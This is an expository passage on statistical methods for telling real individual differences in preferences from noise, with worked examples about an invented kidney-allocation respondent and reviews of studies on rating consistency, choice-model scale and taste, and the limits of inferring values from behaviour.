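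Saravanan and colleagues show that a 50–50 split can come from people who all waver, from two firmly opposed camps, or from people who would all rather not choose. Asking each person the same question repeatedly reveals the camps, but an option to abstain is needed to identify people who have no preference and choose only because the form requires it.

They tested this on synthetic data with a program that had to decide whether to treat disagreement as noise, personalise, or ask more questions. With one anonymous answer per person, it did little better than guessing. It reliably chose correctly only when it had both repeated answers and an option to abstain.

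Another solution is to offer three options. Chidambaram and colleagues draw on a result from economics that, under mild conditions and with enough variety in the questions, one choice among three options per person is enough to identify the distribution of preferences. For example, three options might score 1, 0 and −1 on some feature, with half the population giving that feature a weight of 1 and the other half a weight of −1. Under the standard choice model, each of the outer options would get 38% of the choices and the middle one 24%, whereas each would get a third if everyone were indifferent.

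This identifies the types in the population, but not which type a given person belongs to. An analyst would still need many answers from Mara to place her in a group.

Recording who gave which answers is worthwhile from the start, even for an analyst who wants only the population's average. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) shows that when people differ, an analyst cannot learn the average strength of their preferences from anonymous comparisons. An approximate correction is possible if each answer comes with another from the same person.

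### Does the verdict depend on the assumed population?

The simplest way to find out is to repeat the calculation with other plausible populations, as the table does for Mara. The last row uses the population from the earlier screening example, in which 95% of people match the aggregate exactly and the other 5% have gaps of about 1.0 in either direction. The last column assumes that she answers 80 questions and still chooses the patient with dependents 40% of the time.

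| Assumed population | Best estimate of Mara's gap | Chance that it exceeds 0.5 in size | The same chance with 80 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bell curve, standard deviation 0.3 | −0.38 | 31% | 95% |
| One bell curve, standard deviation 0.6 | −0.79 | 79% | Over 99% |
| One bell curve, standard deviation 0.9 | −1.00 | 89% | Over 99% |
| Majority of 90% and minority of 10% | −1.00 | 67% | Over 99% |
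| 95% match the aggregate exactly | −0.49 | 49% | Over 99% |

With 20 answers, the chance that Mara's gap exceeds 0.5 ranges from 31% to 89%, depending on the assumed population. An analyst who reported only the 79% would hide how much it depends on that assumption.

The other respondents' answers can rule out some rows. If the raw gaps have a variance of 0.57, a standard deviation of 0.3 is too small because it would produce a variance of only about 0.30, and 0.9 is too large because it would produce about 1.02. The population in the last row does not fit either, since it would produce about 0.26.

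The two remaining rows have almost the same variance. To tell them apart, the analyst can simulate questionnaires from each fitted population and compare the number of people at each score with the number in the real data. A minority should show up as a second peak or a longer tail on one side. If both populations fit about equally well, the fair report for Mara is a range of 67% to 79%.

A gap larger than 0.5 is more likely than not on either figure, but neither figure is high enough to be conclusive. With 80 answers at the same rate, the chance would be at least 95% for every population in the table, so the choice of population would hardly matter. Collecting the extra answers on other days would also reduce occasion variation.

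## Asking the same question again

Mara, the invented respondent, gave all 20 of her answers in one afternoon. Pooling them with the population's answers cannot show whether she would have answered differently a week later. To find that out, the analyst has to ask her the same questions again. This is the simplest form of re-elicitation, and psychologists call it a test-retest design.

### Separating lasting differences from passing ones

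Suppose many people answer the same questions on several days. Some of the variation in their answers comes from shared judgment, because nearly everyone favours the same patient in the easier questions. Some comes from stable individual differences, where a person differs from the group in the same way each time. The rest is variation between occasions or residual error, such as a slip of the finger.

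An analyst who has only one answer to each question cannot tell a lasting disagreement with the group from a slip or the effect of a passing mood. If the person answers the questions again, a lasting disagreement should reappear, while a slip or the effect of a mood usually will not.

Generalizability theory, a branch of psychological measurement, splits variance into a part for each source, called a variance component. In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (2016), Leder, Goller and colleagues applied it to taste. They had 95 women rate 100 abstract artworks for liking and 100 men's faces for attractiveness, then rate them again a week later. About half rated by their own taste, and the rest guessed at other people's. The table shows the sources of variation in the first group's ratings.

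| Source of variation | Abstract artworks | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Shared judgment: how much the women as a group liked each item | 15.9% | 44.7% |
| Stable difference: a woman's liking for particular items | 46.5% | 25.7% |
| Stable difference: how generously she rated overall | 13.2% | 9.9% |
| Occasion variation | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| Residual error | 22.6% | 18.2% |

The share for occasion variation is small partly because each woman rated each item only once per session. If she liked one painting better in the second week, the analysis counted the change as residual error. To tell a change of mind from a rating error, researchers need to repeat items within each session as well as across sessions.

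Leder and colleagues also calculated the beholder index, which the psychologist Hönekopp had introduced for faces. It sets aside occasion variation and residual error and gives private taste as a share of what remains. There are two versions:

first index = I / (I + S)

second index = (I + P) / (I + P + S)

S is the variance due to shared judgment, I is the variance due to people's individual liking for particular items, and P is the variance due to how generously they rate overall. The indices were 0.74 and 0.79 for the artworks and 0.36 and 0.44 for the faces, so taste in abstract art was mostly private, while taste in faces was mostly shared.

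The two versions give different explanations for why some people rate everything high. The first attributes it to a habit in using the scale, and the second to taste. Ratings alone cannot show which is right. Mara's questionnaire has no rating scale, so an overall lean towards one kind of patient is a preference, and the second version suits the questionnaire better.

Both indices depend on which questions are asked. According to *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, Hönekopp found that about half of the stable variance in ratings of faces was shared, but the figure changed considerably with how varied the faces were. If all the faces are about equally attractive, people have little to agree on. Mara's questionnaire is an extreme case, because every question poses the same trade-off. Shared judgment cannot vary between identical questions, so the second index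 would be 1 even if people's values barely differed. A high index on a set of hard cases is therefore weak evidence that the population is divided.

A simpler method is to compare how well people agree with themselves and with each other. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* treats the correlation between a person's first and second ratings as the most agreement to expect between two people. When people rated unfamiliar faces on gender, the correlation was 0.87 within a person and 0.79 between people, so nearly all the stable judgment was shared. For dominance, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.37. People were less consistent about dominance, but they disagreed with each other much more than their own inconsistency could explain.

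An average rating can be reliable even when people disagree this much. In Leder and colleagues' study, the average rating of each artwork was very reliable (Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of this, was 0.92), although two women's ratings typically correlated at only about 0.2. With enough raters, an average becomes stable however little they agree. A precise group average is therefore no reason to think that someone far from it has made a mistake.

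### Ten sessions of kidney allocation

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured how much people's answers about which patient should get a kidney change from day to day. They ran two studies, each with up to ten sessions over two weeks. In each session, participants chose between the patients in 60 pairs. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, once in Study One and twice in Study Two. The researchers chose three of these to be easy and three to be controversial.

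Boerstler and colleagues discarded the data from any session in which a participant failed an attention check. The check offered participants a patient whose life the transplant would shorten. After dropping everyone with fewer than 300 answers, the researchers had 19 of 30 people left in Study One and 52 of 82 in Study Two.

Boerstler and colleagues defined a person's stability on a pair as the share of presentations in which they chose the patient they picked more often. Someone who picked the same patient in 8 of 10 presentations was 80% stable. On the easy pairs, average stability was about 99%. On controversial pairs, they reported that an average of around 10–18% of answers changed, but their results for the four pairs that met their definition of controversial (less than 75% agreement between participants) range from 10% to 14%. The share of people who ever changed an answer was much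 larger, since only 5 of the 52 people in Study Two were perfectly stable on all six pairs.

The stability measure counts whichever patient a person chose more often, so someone who tossed a coin for all 20 presentations would still score about 59% on average. On one pair in Study Two, participants chose patient A 52.9% of the time, but their average stability was 86.4%, well above the coin-tosser's score. Most of the near-even split came from people who consistently disagreed with each other.

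Boerstler and colleagues looked for the causes of instability. Haste did not seem to be a cause, since people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. On the evenly split pair, those answers took an average of 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 for the others. Accidental selections were probably rare. Study Two asked people to confirm every choice, and for the repeated pairs they went back less than 2% of the time. Complexity alone was not enough to make answers unstable, because one of the easy pairs differed on all five features and people were still 99% stable on it.

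Close calls were the best-supported explanation. The researchers fitted the standard choice model to each person's answers and used the weights to score both patients in each pair. On the controversial pairs, people whose two scores were closer together gave less stable answers (the correlation between stability and the difference in scores was 0.43). Part of this correlation could be circular, because the model was also fitted to the answers to the repeated pairs, and inconsistent answers make a pair look close. Participants in the study by Keswani and colleagues also changed their answers more often in hard scenarios. That study avoided the circularity by fitting the weights only to scenarios that did not repeat.

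The standard choice model predicts this link, so some of the instability on close calls is ordinary randomness, which sampling error already covers. An analyst cannot avoid this randomness by asking only easy questions. Boerstler and colleagues point out that close calls reveal the most about where a person's judgment switches from one patient to the other.

In a second analysis, Boerstler and colleagues used all the answers, not just the repeated ones, to train models to imitate each participant. They then counted how often two models would choose the same patient across every possible pair. The table gives the averages for random forests, a method that combines many decision trees.

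| Models compared | Answers used for each model | Study One | Study Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | About 60 | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Different people | 300 to 600 | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| A perfectly consistent rule, different sessions | About 60 | 88.3% | 88.6% |

People in Study Two agreed with themselves about six points more than they agreed with strangers, and the real difference is probably larger. In the first two rows, the models of different people used all of each person's sessions, while the models of the same person used one session each. A model trained on 60 answers from one session has more sampling error, which lowers its agreement with any other model. If the comparison between people had also used single sessions, their agreement would probably have been lower than 73.4%.

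The last row shows how much disagreement comes from limited data alone. In Study Two, the rule gave the kidney to whoever had waited longer, broke ties by the number of elderly dependents, and continued down a fixed list. Although the rule was always applied the same way, the models fitted to its choices disagreed on 11.4% of pairs. Real participants were nine percentage points less consistent, which Boerstler and colleagues interpret as evidence that people changed how they made decisions from one session to the next. The comparison doesn't establish this, because someone with constant values who sometimes picks the patient they value less would also be less consistent than the rule. A better benchmark would simulate several sessions from each person's own fitted choice model, including its randomness.

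### What four sessions do for Mara

Suppose Mara answers her questionnaire on four different days and favours the patient with dependents in 8, 4, 11 and 9 of the 20 questions. That is 32 out of 80, or 40%, the same as on the first day. Her four daily log-odds have a variance of 0.45. Sampling error alone would produce about 0.23, so the remaining 0.22 is an estimate of her occasion variation.

Four days are too few to measure a variance well, so the analyst would get a better estimate by combining many people's sessions. Suppose this gives a session variance of 0.25, or a standard deviation of 0.5. For someone who averages 40%, the underlying rate would be between 29% and 52% on about two days in three.

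Occasion variation makes each estimate less reliable. Reliability is the share of the variance in people's estimates that comes from stable differences between them:

reliability = σ² / (σ² + τ²/k + s²)

Here σ² is the variance of the stable differences, τ² is the session variance, k is the number of sessions, and s² is the squared standard error from all the person's answers together. The formula is the earlier shrinkage factor with session variance added to the error. It is also the expected correlation between two sets of estimates if everyone went through two rounds of k sessions.

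With σ² at 0.36, Mara's first session has a reliability of 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.25 + 0.21) = 0.44, down from 0.63 when the analyst ignored occasion variation. The best estimate of her gap moves from −0.79 to −0.55, and the chance that the gap is larger than 0.5 in size falls from 79% to about 55%. Four sessions with the same average raise that chance to about 94%.

| Mara's answers, 40% for the patient with dependents | Reliability | Chance that her gap exceeds 0.5 | The same chance if σ² is only 0.11 |
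|---|---|---|---|
| 20 in one session | 0.44 | 55% | 20% |
| 80 in one session | 0.54 | 67% | 28% |
| 20 spread over four sessions | 0.57 | 71% | 31% |
| 80 spread over four sessions | 0.76 | 94% | 68% |

Twenty answers spread over four days are slightly more informative than 80 from a single afternoon. Even an unlimited number of answers from that afternoon would leave the chance at 73%, because they would all share whatever was peculiar to that day.

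The last column covers the easy mistake of counting occasion variation as stable difference. The earlier estimate of 0.36 came from subtracting sampling error from the variance of everyone's raw gaps. If each person had answered in only one session, that figure would also include the 0.25 of occasion variation, leaving only 0.11 for stable differences. People would then differ much less than they had seemed to, and a large gap like Mara's would more often come from an unusual day. An analyst therefore needs repeated sessions from a random sample of the population as well as from the people who look unusual.

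The assumption that Mara's average stayed the same was also generous. Someone flagged as unusual will usually give later answers that are closer to the group's, because of regression to the mean. If she had instead chosen each patient in 40 of the 80 questions, the chance of a gap larger than 0.5 would be 69% with σ² at 0.36.

Before averaging the sessions, the analyst should look at them in order. Keswani and colleagues found that the models fitted to a person's sessions differed more as the time between sessions grew. Some participants came to rely on fewer features, while others varied without any clear direction. If Mara's count had fallen from 11 to 9 to 8 to 4, the average would be the same 40%, but it might describe a view she was abandoning. Keswani and colleagues argue that a system should follow a change that comes from reflection and ignore one that comes from tiredness, but they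 acknowledge that choices alone do not show which it was.

### When there is no settled view

Averaging a person's answers over sessions only makes sense if the person has a view for the average to approach. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) argues that many of the ratings used to train language models do not reflect such a view. It draws on survey research by the political scientist Converse, who reported in 1964 that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated, as if many had no opinion and answered anyway.

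Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four types of response. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but must respond. A person forms a constructed preference on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind, so it can change with the wording or the day. A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the task or from the person misreading it. A genuine preference stays much the same over time and across equivalent wordings.

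Non-attitudes and constructed preferences are both unsettled, but Ghafouri and colleagues would treat them differently. They would discard non-attitudes or give them less weight, because non-attitudes carry no information about values. They would keep constructed preferences, which still show which considerations a person finds relevant, but interpret them cautiously and try to ask the question better.

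Their first test used PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies. They compared the ratings that the same person had given to nearly identical exchanges, and in 136 of 683 pairs (20%) the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. This share depends heavily on which pairs are counted, and a robustness check on a much larger pool put it at about 55%. They then narrowed the 136 to 44 cases in which the prompt, the reply and the model were exactly the same. One person had rated a chatbot's polite answer to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

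Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine preference that had not yet settled. They had selected all 44 for inconsistency, which excluded people who gave the same rating twice, so the shares of non-attitudes (57%) and genuine preferences (2%) don't apply to PRISM ratings as a whole.

In classifying the cases, Ghafouri and colleagues also relied on their own judgment of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the exchange. They classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, as non-attitudes. They see this pattern as support for their categories, but they assigned those categories partly by content.

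The second test used *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), a dataset in which 100 people each rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts to an AI system, from 0 (benign) to 100 (extremely harmful). Nobody rated a prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared each person's ratings of similar prompts instead. For three pairs of prompts that they judged equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to one request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to another.

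The reactor pair is weaker evidence of individual inconsistency than it looks. The average rating was 79.6 for one wording and 64.7 for the other, so the group found the first more harmful. People may have seen a difference in meaning that the researchers did not. A pair about finding weaknesses in software is more convincing because its averages were almost equal, at 48.2 and 49.3, yet 22.2% of the people who rated both prompts gave ratings more than 30 points apart.

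### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

If inconsistent answers carry little information, an obvious remedy is to drop the people who give them. Ghafouri and colleagues report that doing this with the harm ratings reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters also rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. Less consistent raters in this dataset were therefore more permissive, and their inconsistencies did not simply cancel out.

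The appendix by Li and colleagues suggests a smaller effect on the verdicts than the reported 18.6%. They repeatedly drew five raters and took the majority's verdict on whether a prompt scored above 50. Compared with draws from all raters, draws from the more consistent half changed 17 of the 150 verdicts, or about 11%, and draws from the less consistent half changed 11. The 18.6% seems to match the two counts added together. Li and colleagues also deliberately over-sampled borderline prompts, with 64% of the set planned for the middle of the harm range. Verdicts on such prompts are easy to reverse, so the effect would probably be smaller on an ordinary mix.

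The measure of inconsistency is a bigger problem. Ghafouri and colleagues had no repeated prompts, so they measured how widely a person's ratings varied across different prompts on the same theme, relative to random sets of that person's ratings. By this measure, someone who rates a mild prompt about self-harm at 10 and a severe one at 90 looks inconsistent, while someone who rates both at 90 looks consistent. The filter may therefore remove people who draw careful distinctions, or people who are sincerely more permissive, and so treat a real difference as error. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the models trained on the ratings.

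Ghafouri and colleagues also discuss the objection that richer noise models could handle the problem, for example by giving each rater a separate reliability or letting some questions be noisier than others. They accept that such models are available, but answer that the four types of response need different treatment, which extra noise parameters would not provide. They add that standard noise models are poorly suited to errors that tend in one direction.

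The reply is right about much of the statistics. The session variance in Mara's calculation is an extra noise term of this kind, and including it corrected a probability that had been far too high. A model could also include a tendency towards permissive ratings. But estimating these terms requires repeated questions, which most such datasets lack. Adding noise terms also can't settle whether the average of someone's changing answers should count as their view.

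The analyst can at least check whether Mara is unusually changeable. Her estimated session variance of 0.22 is close to the population's 0.25, so she seems no less settled than other people. But her preference is weak. She favoured the extra years on three of the four days and narrowly favoured the patient with dependents on the other. Letting her decline to choose would help show whether she has a mild preference or none.

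### Spacing, reordering and disguising the repeats

Someone who remembers an earlier answer may repeat it to appear consistent, which makes their views look more stable than they are. A longer interval reduces this risk but leaves more time for their views to really change. Leder and colleagues waited a week, while Keswani and colleagues left up to three days between sessions. When a question is repeated within a session, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend placing at least 20 other items in between. For a thorough study, they suggest asking 20–30% of the questions again after one to two weeks.

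Boerstler and colleagues also made the repeats harder to recognise. They hid the six pairs among about 50 others, switched the patients between left and right, and listed the features in a different order. Switching sides also helps detect people who always pick the patient on the left. They would look perfectly stable if the layout never changed, but would seem to change their minds whenever the patients swapped places. Mara's questionnaire would need similar care, because anyone answering 20 versions of one trade-off will soon notice the repetition. The analyst could mix these versions with questions about other features, and should not show Mara her earlier answers until the measuring is over.

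Rewording a question is a separate test from repeating it. If Mara answers differently when "dependents" becomes "people who rely on the patient", the cause could be the new wording or being asked on a different day. An analyst who wants to measure both effects should repeat some questions word for word and reword others.

Repeating questions need not cost much. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, a project collecting 10,000 ratings at $0.50 each would pay $250 more to repeat 5% of them. They recommend repeating 15 to 20 items per person to measure that person's consistency, though the result is still approximate. If someone gives the same answer on 17 of 20 repeats (85%), the margin of error is about 16 percentage points either way.

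### Stable answers can still be wrong

Repeating a question reveals only errors that change from one answer to the next. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a rater who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when others take it to mean "supportive". This rater may give the same ratings every time and so pass every consistency test. Similarly, if Mara thinks that "dependents" means young children, she will probably think so on all four days.

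Leaving a feature such as the patient's age out of the choice model would have an equally persistent effect. The 94% chance of a sizeable real difference accounts for variation between occasions, but it still holds only if context mismatch and choice-model bias contribute nothing.

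## How a wrong model of choice makes someone look different

The simplest cause of choice-model bias is a wrong value for the rationality parameter, β. The example of Mara, the invented respondent, fixes β at 1 for everyone. But some people choose less consistently than others, and an analyst who ignores this can mistake an inconsistent person for one with unusual values.

### Low reliability can look like weak values

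Ines and Tom, two more invented respondents, answer a longer kidney questionnaire in which dependents and extra years vary separately. With β fixed at 1, Ines's fitted weights are 1.2 for dependents and 0.6 for extra years, and Tom's are 0.6 and 0.3. When two patients are equal on extra years but one is one point higher on dependents, Ines chooses that patient 77% of the time and Tom 65%.

These weights make Ines and Tom look quite different, but both count dependents twice as much as extra years. If each had value weights of 0.67 and 0.33, a β of 1.8 for Ines and 0.9 for Tom would produce exactly these answers. Tom would then share Ines's priorities but act on them less reliably. Or he might be just as reliable as Ines and care half as much about both features. More answers of this kind can't show which is true, because only the product of β and the weights can be inferred from them. In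 a simulated grid with two rewards in *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), a simulated person with the same β behaves more rationally when both rewards are worth 4 than when both are worth 1.

Ratios help here because β cancels out of them. Researchers in choice modelling, who fit models like this one to decisions about travel, health or shopping, usually divide by the weight on money. *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* (Hess, 2026) uses travel as an example. If a traveller's weights are 0.02 for a minute saved and 0.10 for a pound saved, a minute is worth 20 pence. Someone half as reliable would have weights of 0.01 and 0.05, and a minute would still be worth 20 pence.

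When a ratio of two weights is unusual, the ratio alone doesn't show which weight is responsible. Hess considers how income might affect the value of travel time. A high earner may value a minute at twice the usual figure because money matters half as much to her, or because time and every other feature of the journey except its price matter twice as much. Her choices would be more consistent in the second case, since her weights would be larger, but Hess points out that this clue works only if everyone's answers are equally reliable. In the kidney example, a low ratio of the weight on dependents to the weight on years could likewise mean that someone cares little about dependents or a great deal about years.

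Mara's 20 questions all pose the same trade-off, so the analyst cannot even estimate a ratio from them. The analyst would need questions in which the two features vary separately, like those Ines and Tom answered, to compare her priorities with the group's independently of reliability.

### The dispute over scale and taste

Choice modellers call differences in reliability "scale" and differences in priorities "taste", and they disagree about whether a model can measure how much each varies across a population. The generalized multinomial logit model, a popular tool for this, gives each person a scale factor as well as individual weights.

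Hess and Rose reject this approach in *Can Scale and Coefficient Heterogeneity Be Separated in Random Coefficients Models?* (2012). They accept that people differ in scale, but call attempts to separate it from taste "misguided". In *Correlation and scale in mixed logit models* (2017), Hess and Train compare the generalized model with mixed logit, which draws each person's weights from a population distribution, much like the hierarchical model described earlier. Differences in scale make all of a person's weights rise or fall together, which creates correlations between weights. Mixed logit already allows for these correlations, and the generalized model is a restricted version of it.

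Differences in taste can produce the same correlations. People who care more about dependents may also care more about extra years, perhaps because they take the whole decision more seriously. Davis, Burton and Kragt describe a model that can estimate differences in reliability between two groups, but it applies when the groups have the same underlying preferences, which an analyst testing whether someone's preferences differ can't assume.

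Hess and Rose seem to be right that choices alone can't separate scale from taste. Asking the same question again doesn't help either, since someone who splits their answers evenly may be unreliable or may find the options equally good. But the dispute matters less for relative priorities, which an analyst can recover without separating the two.

Recovering the ratios between weights still requires care in modeling how values vary between people. Some studies find that a model fits better when the researcher estimates the ratios directly ("willingness-to-pay space"), and others find a better fit with separate weights ("preference space"). Hess attributes the disagreement to different assumptions about how values vary. Assuming that the weights on time and cost are independent implies that people who are more sensitive to cost tend to place a lower value on time. If instead the value of time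 is independent of sensitivity to cost, people who are more sensitive to cost must also be more sensitive to time. The two versions become the same model in a common case, where the weights are lognormal and the analyst estimates all the correlations.

A hierarchical model of someone like Tom should let the weights correlate. His low figures for dependents and for years can then be treated as one pattern rather than as two separate oddities, as they would be with independent weights. Even with correlations, the model can't distinguish low reliability from mild concern as the cause.

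### Coin flips pull answers towards 50%

Random answers pull a person's choice rate in a predictable direction. Suppose someone who favours the patient with dependents 70% of the time starts answering a share e of the questions by flipping a coin. The new rate is:

(1 − e) × 70% + e × 50%

With half the answers random, the rate falls to 60%. With three-quarters random it is 55%, and with all of them random it is 50%. Lowering β also moves the rate toward 50%, as long as β stays above zero. A person at 55% could therefore have the same values as the typical person and a β of 0.24. But Mara is at 40%, and random answers can't lower a 70% rate below 50% on average.

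Random answers could still produce this result in a short questionnaire. Someone who flipped a coin for all 20 questions would choose the patient with dependents 8 times or fewer in about one questionnaire in four. Over the 80 answers that Mara gave on four days, the chance of a coin choosing that patient 32 times or fewer is about one in 20. Random answering is therefore a plausible explanation for her first afternoon but a much weaker one for all four days.

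If Mara does answer partly at random, her values are probably further from the group's than they look. Suppose half of her answers are coin flips. To reach 40% overall, she would have to favour the patient with dependents in only 30% of the other half, which makes her gap −1.69 instead of −1.25. Unlike shrinkage, this correction moves her estimate away from the group. It also more than doubles the standard error, from 0.46 to about 1.04.

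A true reversal needs an error that favours one side. If a 70% chooser mixed up the two response buttons throughout, the recorded rate would be 30%, and mixing them up on three-quarters of the questions would give Mara's 40%. Always picking the patient on the left would also cause a reversal if that patient usually had more years to gain.

### When noise looks like a preference

In Mara's questionnaire, a rate of 50% means indifference, so random answers make a person look more indifferent. In many other tasks, the midpoint stands for a definite preference, so random answers can make a person appear to have that preference.

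Economists often measure attitudes to risk with a price list, a series of choices between a safer and a riskier gamble in which the riskier one gradually improves. The later a person switches to the riskier gamble, the more averse to risk they seem. Several studies had found that people with lower cognitive ability were more risk-averse. Andersson, Holm and colleagues suspected that these people were simply choosing more randomly. Their 2013 working paper, *Risk aversion relates to cognitive ability*, used two lists designed to test this.

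Each list had ten decisions. In the first list, the safer gamble paid 30 or 50 Danish crowns with equal chances. The riskier one paid 5 or 60 crowns at the top of the list and 5 or 220 at the bottom. Someone who cared only about the average payoff would choose the safer gamble twice and then switch. In the second list, which had slightly different payoffs, the same person would choose the safer gamble five times.

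Now suppose a person answers a share e of the decisions at random. If k is the number of safe choices they would make without errors, the expected number is:

k + e × (5 − k)

Random answers pull the number of safe choices towards 5, the middle of the list. On the first list, someone who cared only about the average payoff but answered at random a fraction e of the time would make 2 + 3e safe choices on average, and so look risk-averse. Risk-averse people can look more cautious than they are on one list and less cautious on the other. The table shows this for someone with the average risk aversion that Andersson and colleagues estimated (0.25 on a standard scale where 0 means caring only about the average payoff).

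| Safe choices out of ten | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| No random answers | 3 | 6 |
| Half the answers random | 4 | 5.5 |
| How random answers make the person look | More cautious | Less cautious |

Andersson and colleagues gave the lists to adults drawn from the general Danish population, who also took an intelligence test of 20 puzzles. People with higher scores tended to make fewer safe choices on the first list (correlation −0.073, 1,756 people) and more on the second (+0.114, 1,142 people). Among the 905 people with usable answers to both lists, the correlations were −0.120 and +0.084. These correlations are small, but a stable link between ability and risk aversion should not change sign with the list.

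The researchers then fitted a choice model to both lists together. When they assumed that everyone's choices were equally noisy, higher ability was associated with slightly lower risk aversion. When they also let the noise depend on ability, age and other characteristics, the link with risk aversion was no longer statistically significant, while higher ability was clearly associated with less noise. This removes most of the evidence that ability and risk aversion are related, though it doesn't prove that they are unrelated.

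People who scored higher on agreeableness and openness in a personality test were more risk-averse in both versions of the model, so allowing for noise did not remove every difference. A wrong assumption about noise can hide a real difference as well as create a false one. Age was linked to lower risk aversion, but the link was significant only in the version with varying noise, because older people also answered more randomly, which hid the link in the other version.

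The same thing could happen with kidneys. Suppose people answer ten questions about whether a kidney should go to a patient with dependents or to one who would gain more years of life. The gap is one year in the first question, two in the second, and so on up to ten. If the typical person favours the patient with dependents in the first eight questions, someone with the same values who answers half the questions at random will do so in 6.5 on average. That person will seem to give extra years more weight than most people do. If the years rose in larger steps, so that the typical person switched after two questions, the person answering half at random would favour the patient with dependents in 3.5 on average, and would seem to give extra years less weight than most people do.

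To limit the problem, Andersson and colleagues recommend balancing the task, so that some lists have their natural switching point above the middle and others below it. Because balancing is only a partial solution, they also recommend letting noise vary between people when fitting the model. With enough varied questions, a researcher can estimate a separate error rate for each person.

### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the matter

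So far, we have assumed that people tend to choose what they value but sometimes make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could learn without that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner. The reward function scores every action in every situation and represents what the person values. The planner turns those scores into behaviour, including the person's biases and mistakes. The standard choice model is one possible planner.

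Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more data cannot help. They prove that any reward function is still compatible with that behaviour, because for any behaviour there is a planner that produces it while ignoring the reward function.

Mara's answers could therefore mean that she gives extra years more weight and usually acts on it. They could also mean that she favours patients with dependents but tends to choose the option she values less, or that she has no values in the matter and follows a habit. The last two readings sound absurd, and it is natural to apply Occam's razor and prefer the simplest explanation.

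Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour does not reliably identify their values. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A planner and reward function that fit a person can generate that person's behaviour with little extra code, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. But some absurd explanations are hardly any longer than that program. One combines a planner that always produces the observed behaviour with a reward function that is zero everywhere. Another uses a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, which makes all of the person's behaviour perfectly rational.

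If a planner and a reward function produce some behaviour, reversing both produces the same behaviour, because the two reversals cancel out. The reversed explanation needs only a little more code, so we can't use simplicity to tell a person's values from their exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to include the strength of each bias. In one experiment they cite, people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Such detail makes the explanation longer. The results also assume a reasonable programming language, because someone could invent one in which the sensible explanation was the shortest.

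"Mara has unusual values" and "Mara has ordinary values and an unusual bias" can fit her answers equally well, and simplicity is a poor guide to which is true. This ambiguity is more troubling than the extreme possibility that she always prefers the opposite of what she chooses, which few analysts would seriously consider.

### What an analyst can add to behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding normative assumptions, or assumptions about what people are likely to value and what counts as a mistake. People often agree when they judge each other's mistakes. Since the proof applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions they did not learn from observation.

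The standard choice model requires β to be positive, which means it assumes that people tend to choose what they value. If Mara's β were −1, her log-odds of −0.41 would mean that she put dependents first, like most people, and her gap from the group would shrink to −0.44. Her answers are consistent with this, so the model rules it out only by assumption.

That assumption is easy to defend, but others could be unfair to someone with unusual values. If the analyst assumes that reasonable people have roughly the majority's priorities, much of any large gap between a person's inferred values and the group's counts as a mistake by definition. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that judgments of rationality vary between cultures, between individuals and even within one person. Two competent analysts could therefore make different assumptions and reach different conclusions about the same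 respondent.

Another approach is to assume that people share their biases, so that data from many people or tasks can reveal them. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) report in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn biases from behaviour on several similar tasks, and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge of the biases. Chan and colleagues add that the method was only slightly better than assuming the standard model, a result Shah and colleagues attributed to the limitations of their neural network.

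When everyone shares a bias, the gap between Mara's estimate and the aggregate is more reliable than either estimate. If a flaw in the questionnaire adds 0.5 to everyone's log-odds, both estimates are wrong by 0.5, and the error cancels out of the gap. But if most people have the bias and Mara does not, the gap includes the group's error. Suppose the questionnaire always lists the patient with dependents first, which adds 0.5 to the typical person's log-odds but has no effect on Mara. The typical person's values would then correspond to 0.35 instead of 0.85, and her gap would be −0.75. An analyst who assumed the bias was universal would attribute the other 0.5 of the estimated gap to her values.

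The remaining option is to find evidence beyond choices. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has to call or fold. She may want to win money or to charm Bob by letting him win. If she wants the money and judges from the cards that her hand is stronger, she will call. If she wants Bob to win and judges from his confidence that his hand is stronger, she will also call. Her reasoning differs between the two cases, so an observer who could follow it could tell what she wanted.

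This would work for a computer program with clearly labelled steps, but Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that nobody knows how to label the steps in a human brain. Mara's stated reasons are the nearest practical substitute. But stating reasons is also behaviour, so using them requires the further assumption that she understands her reasons and reports them honestly.

The next table shows how much these assumptions matter. It ignores sampling error in Mara's 40% and changes only the model of how people choose.

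| Assumed way of choosing | Mara's values, in log-odds | Her gap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, β of 1 for everyone | −0.41 | −1.25 |
| Mara is twice as reliable as the group | −0.20 | −1.05 |
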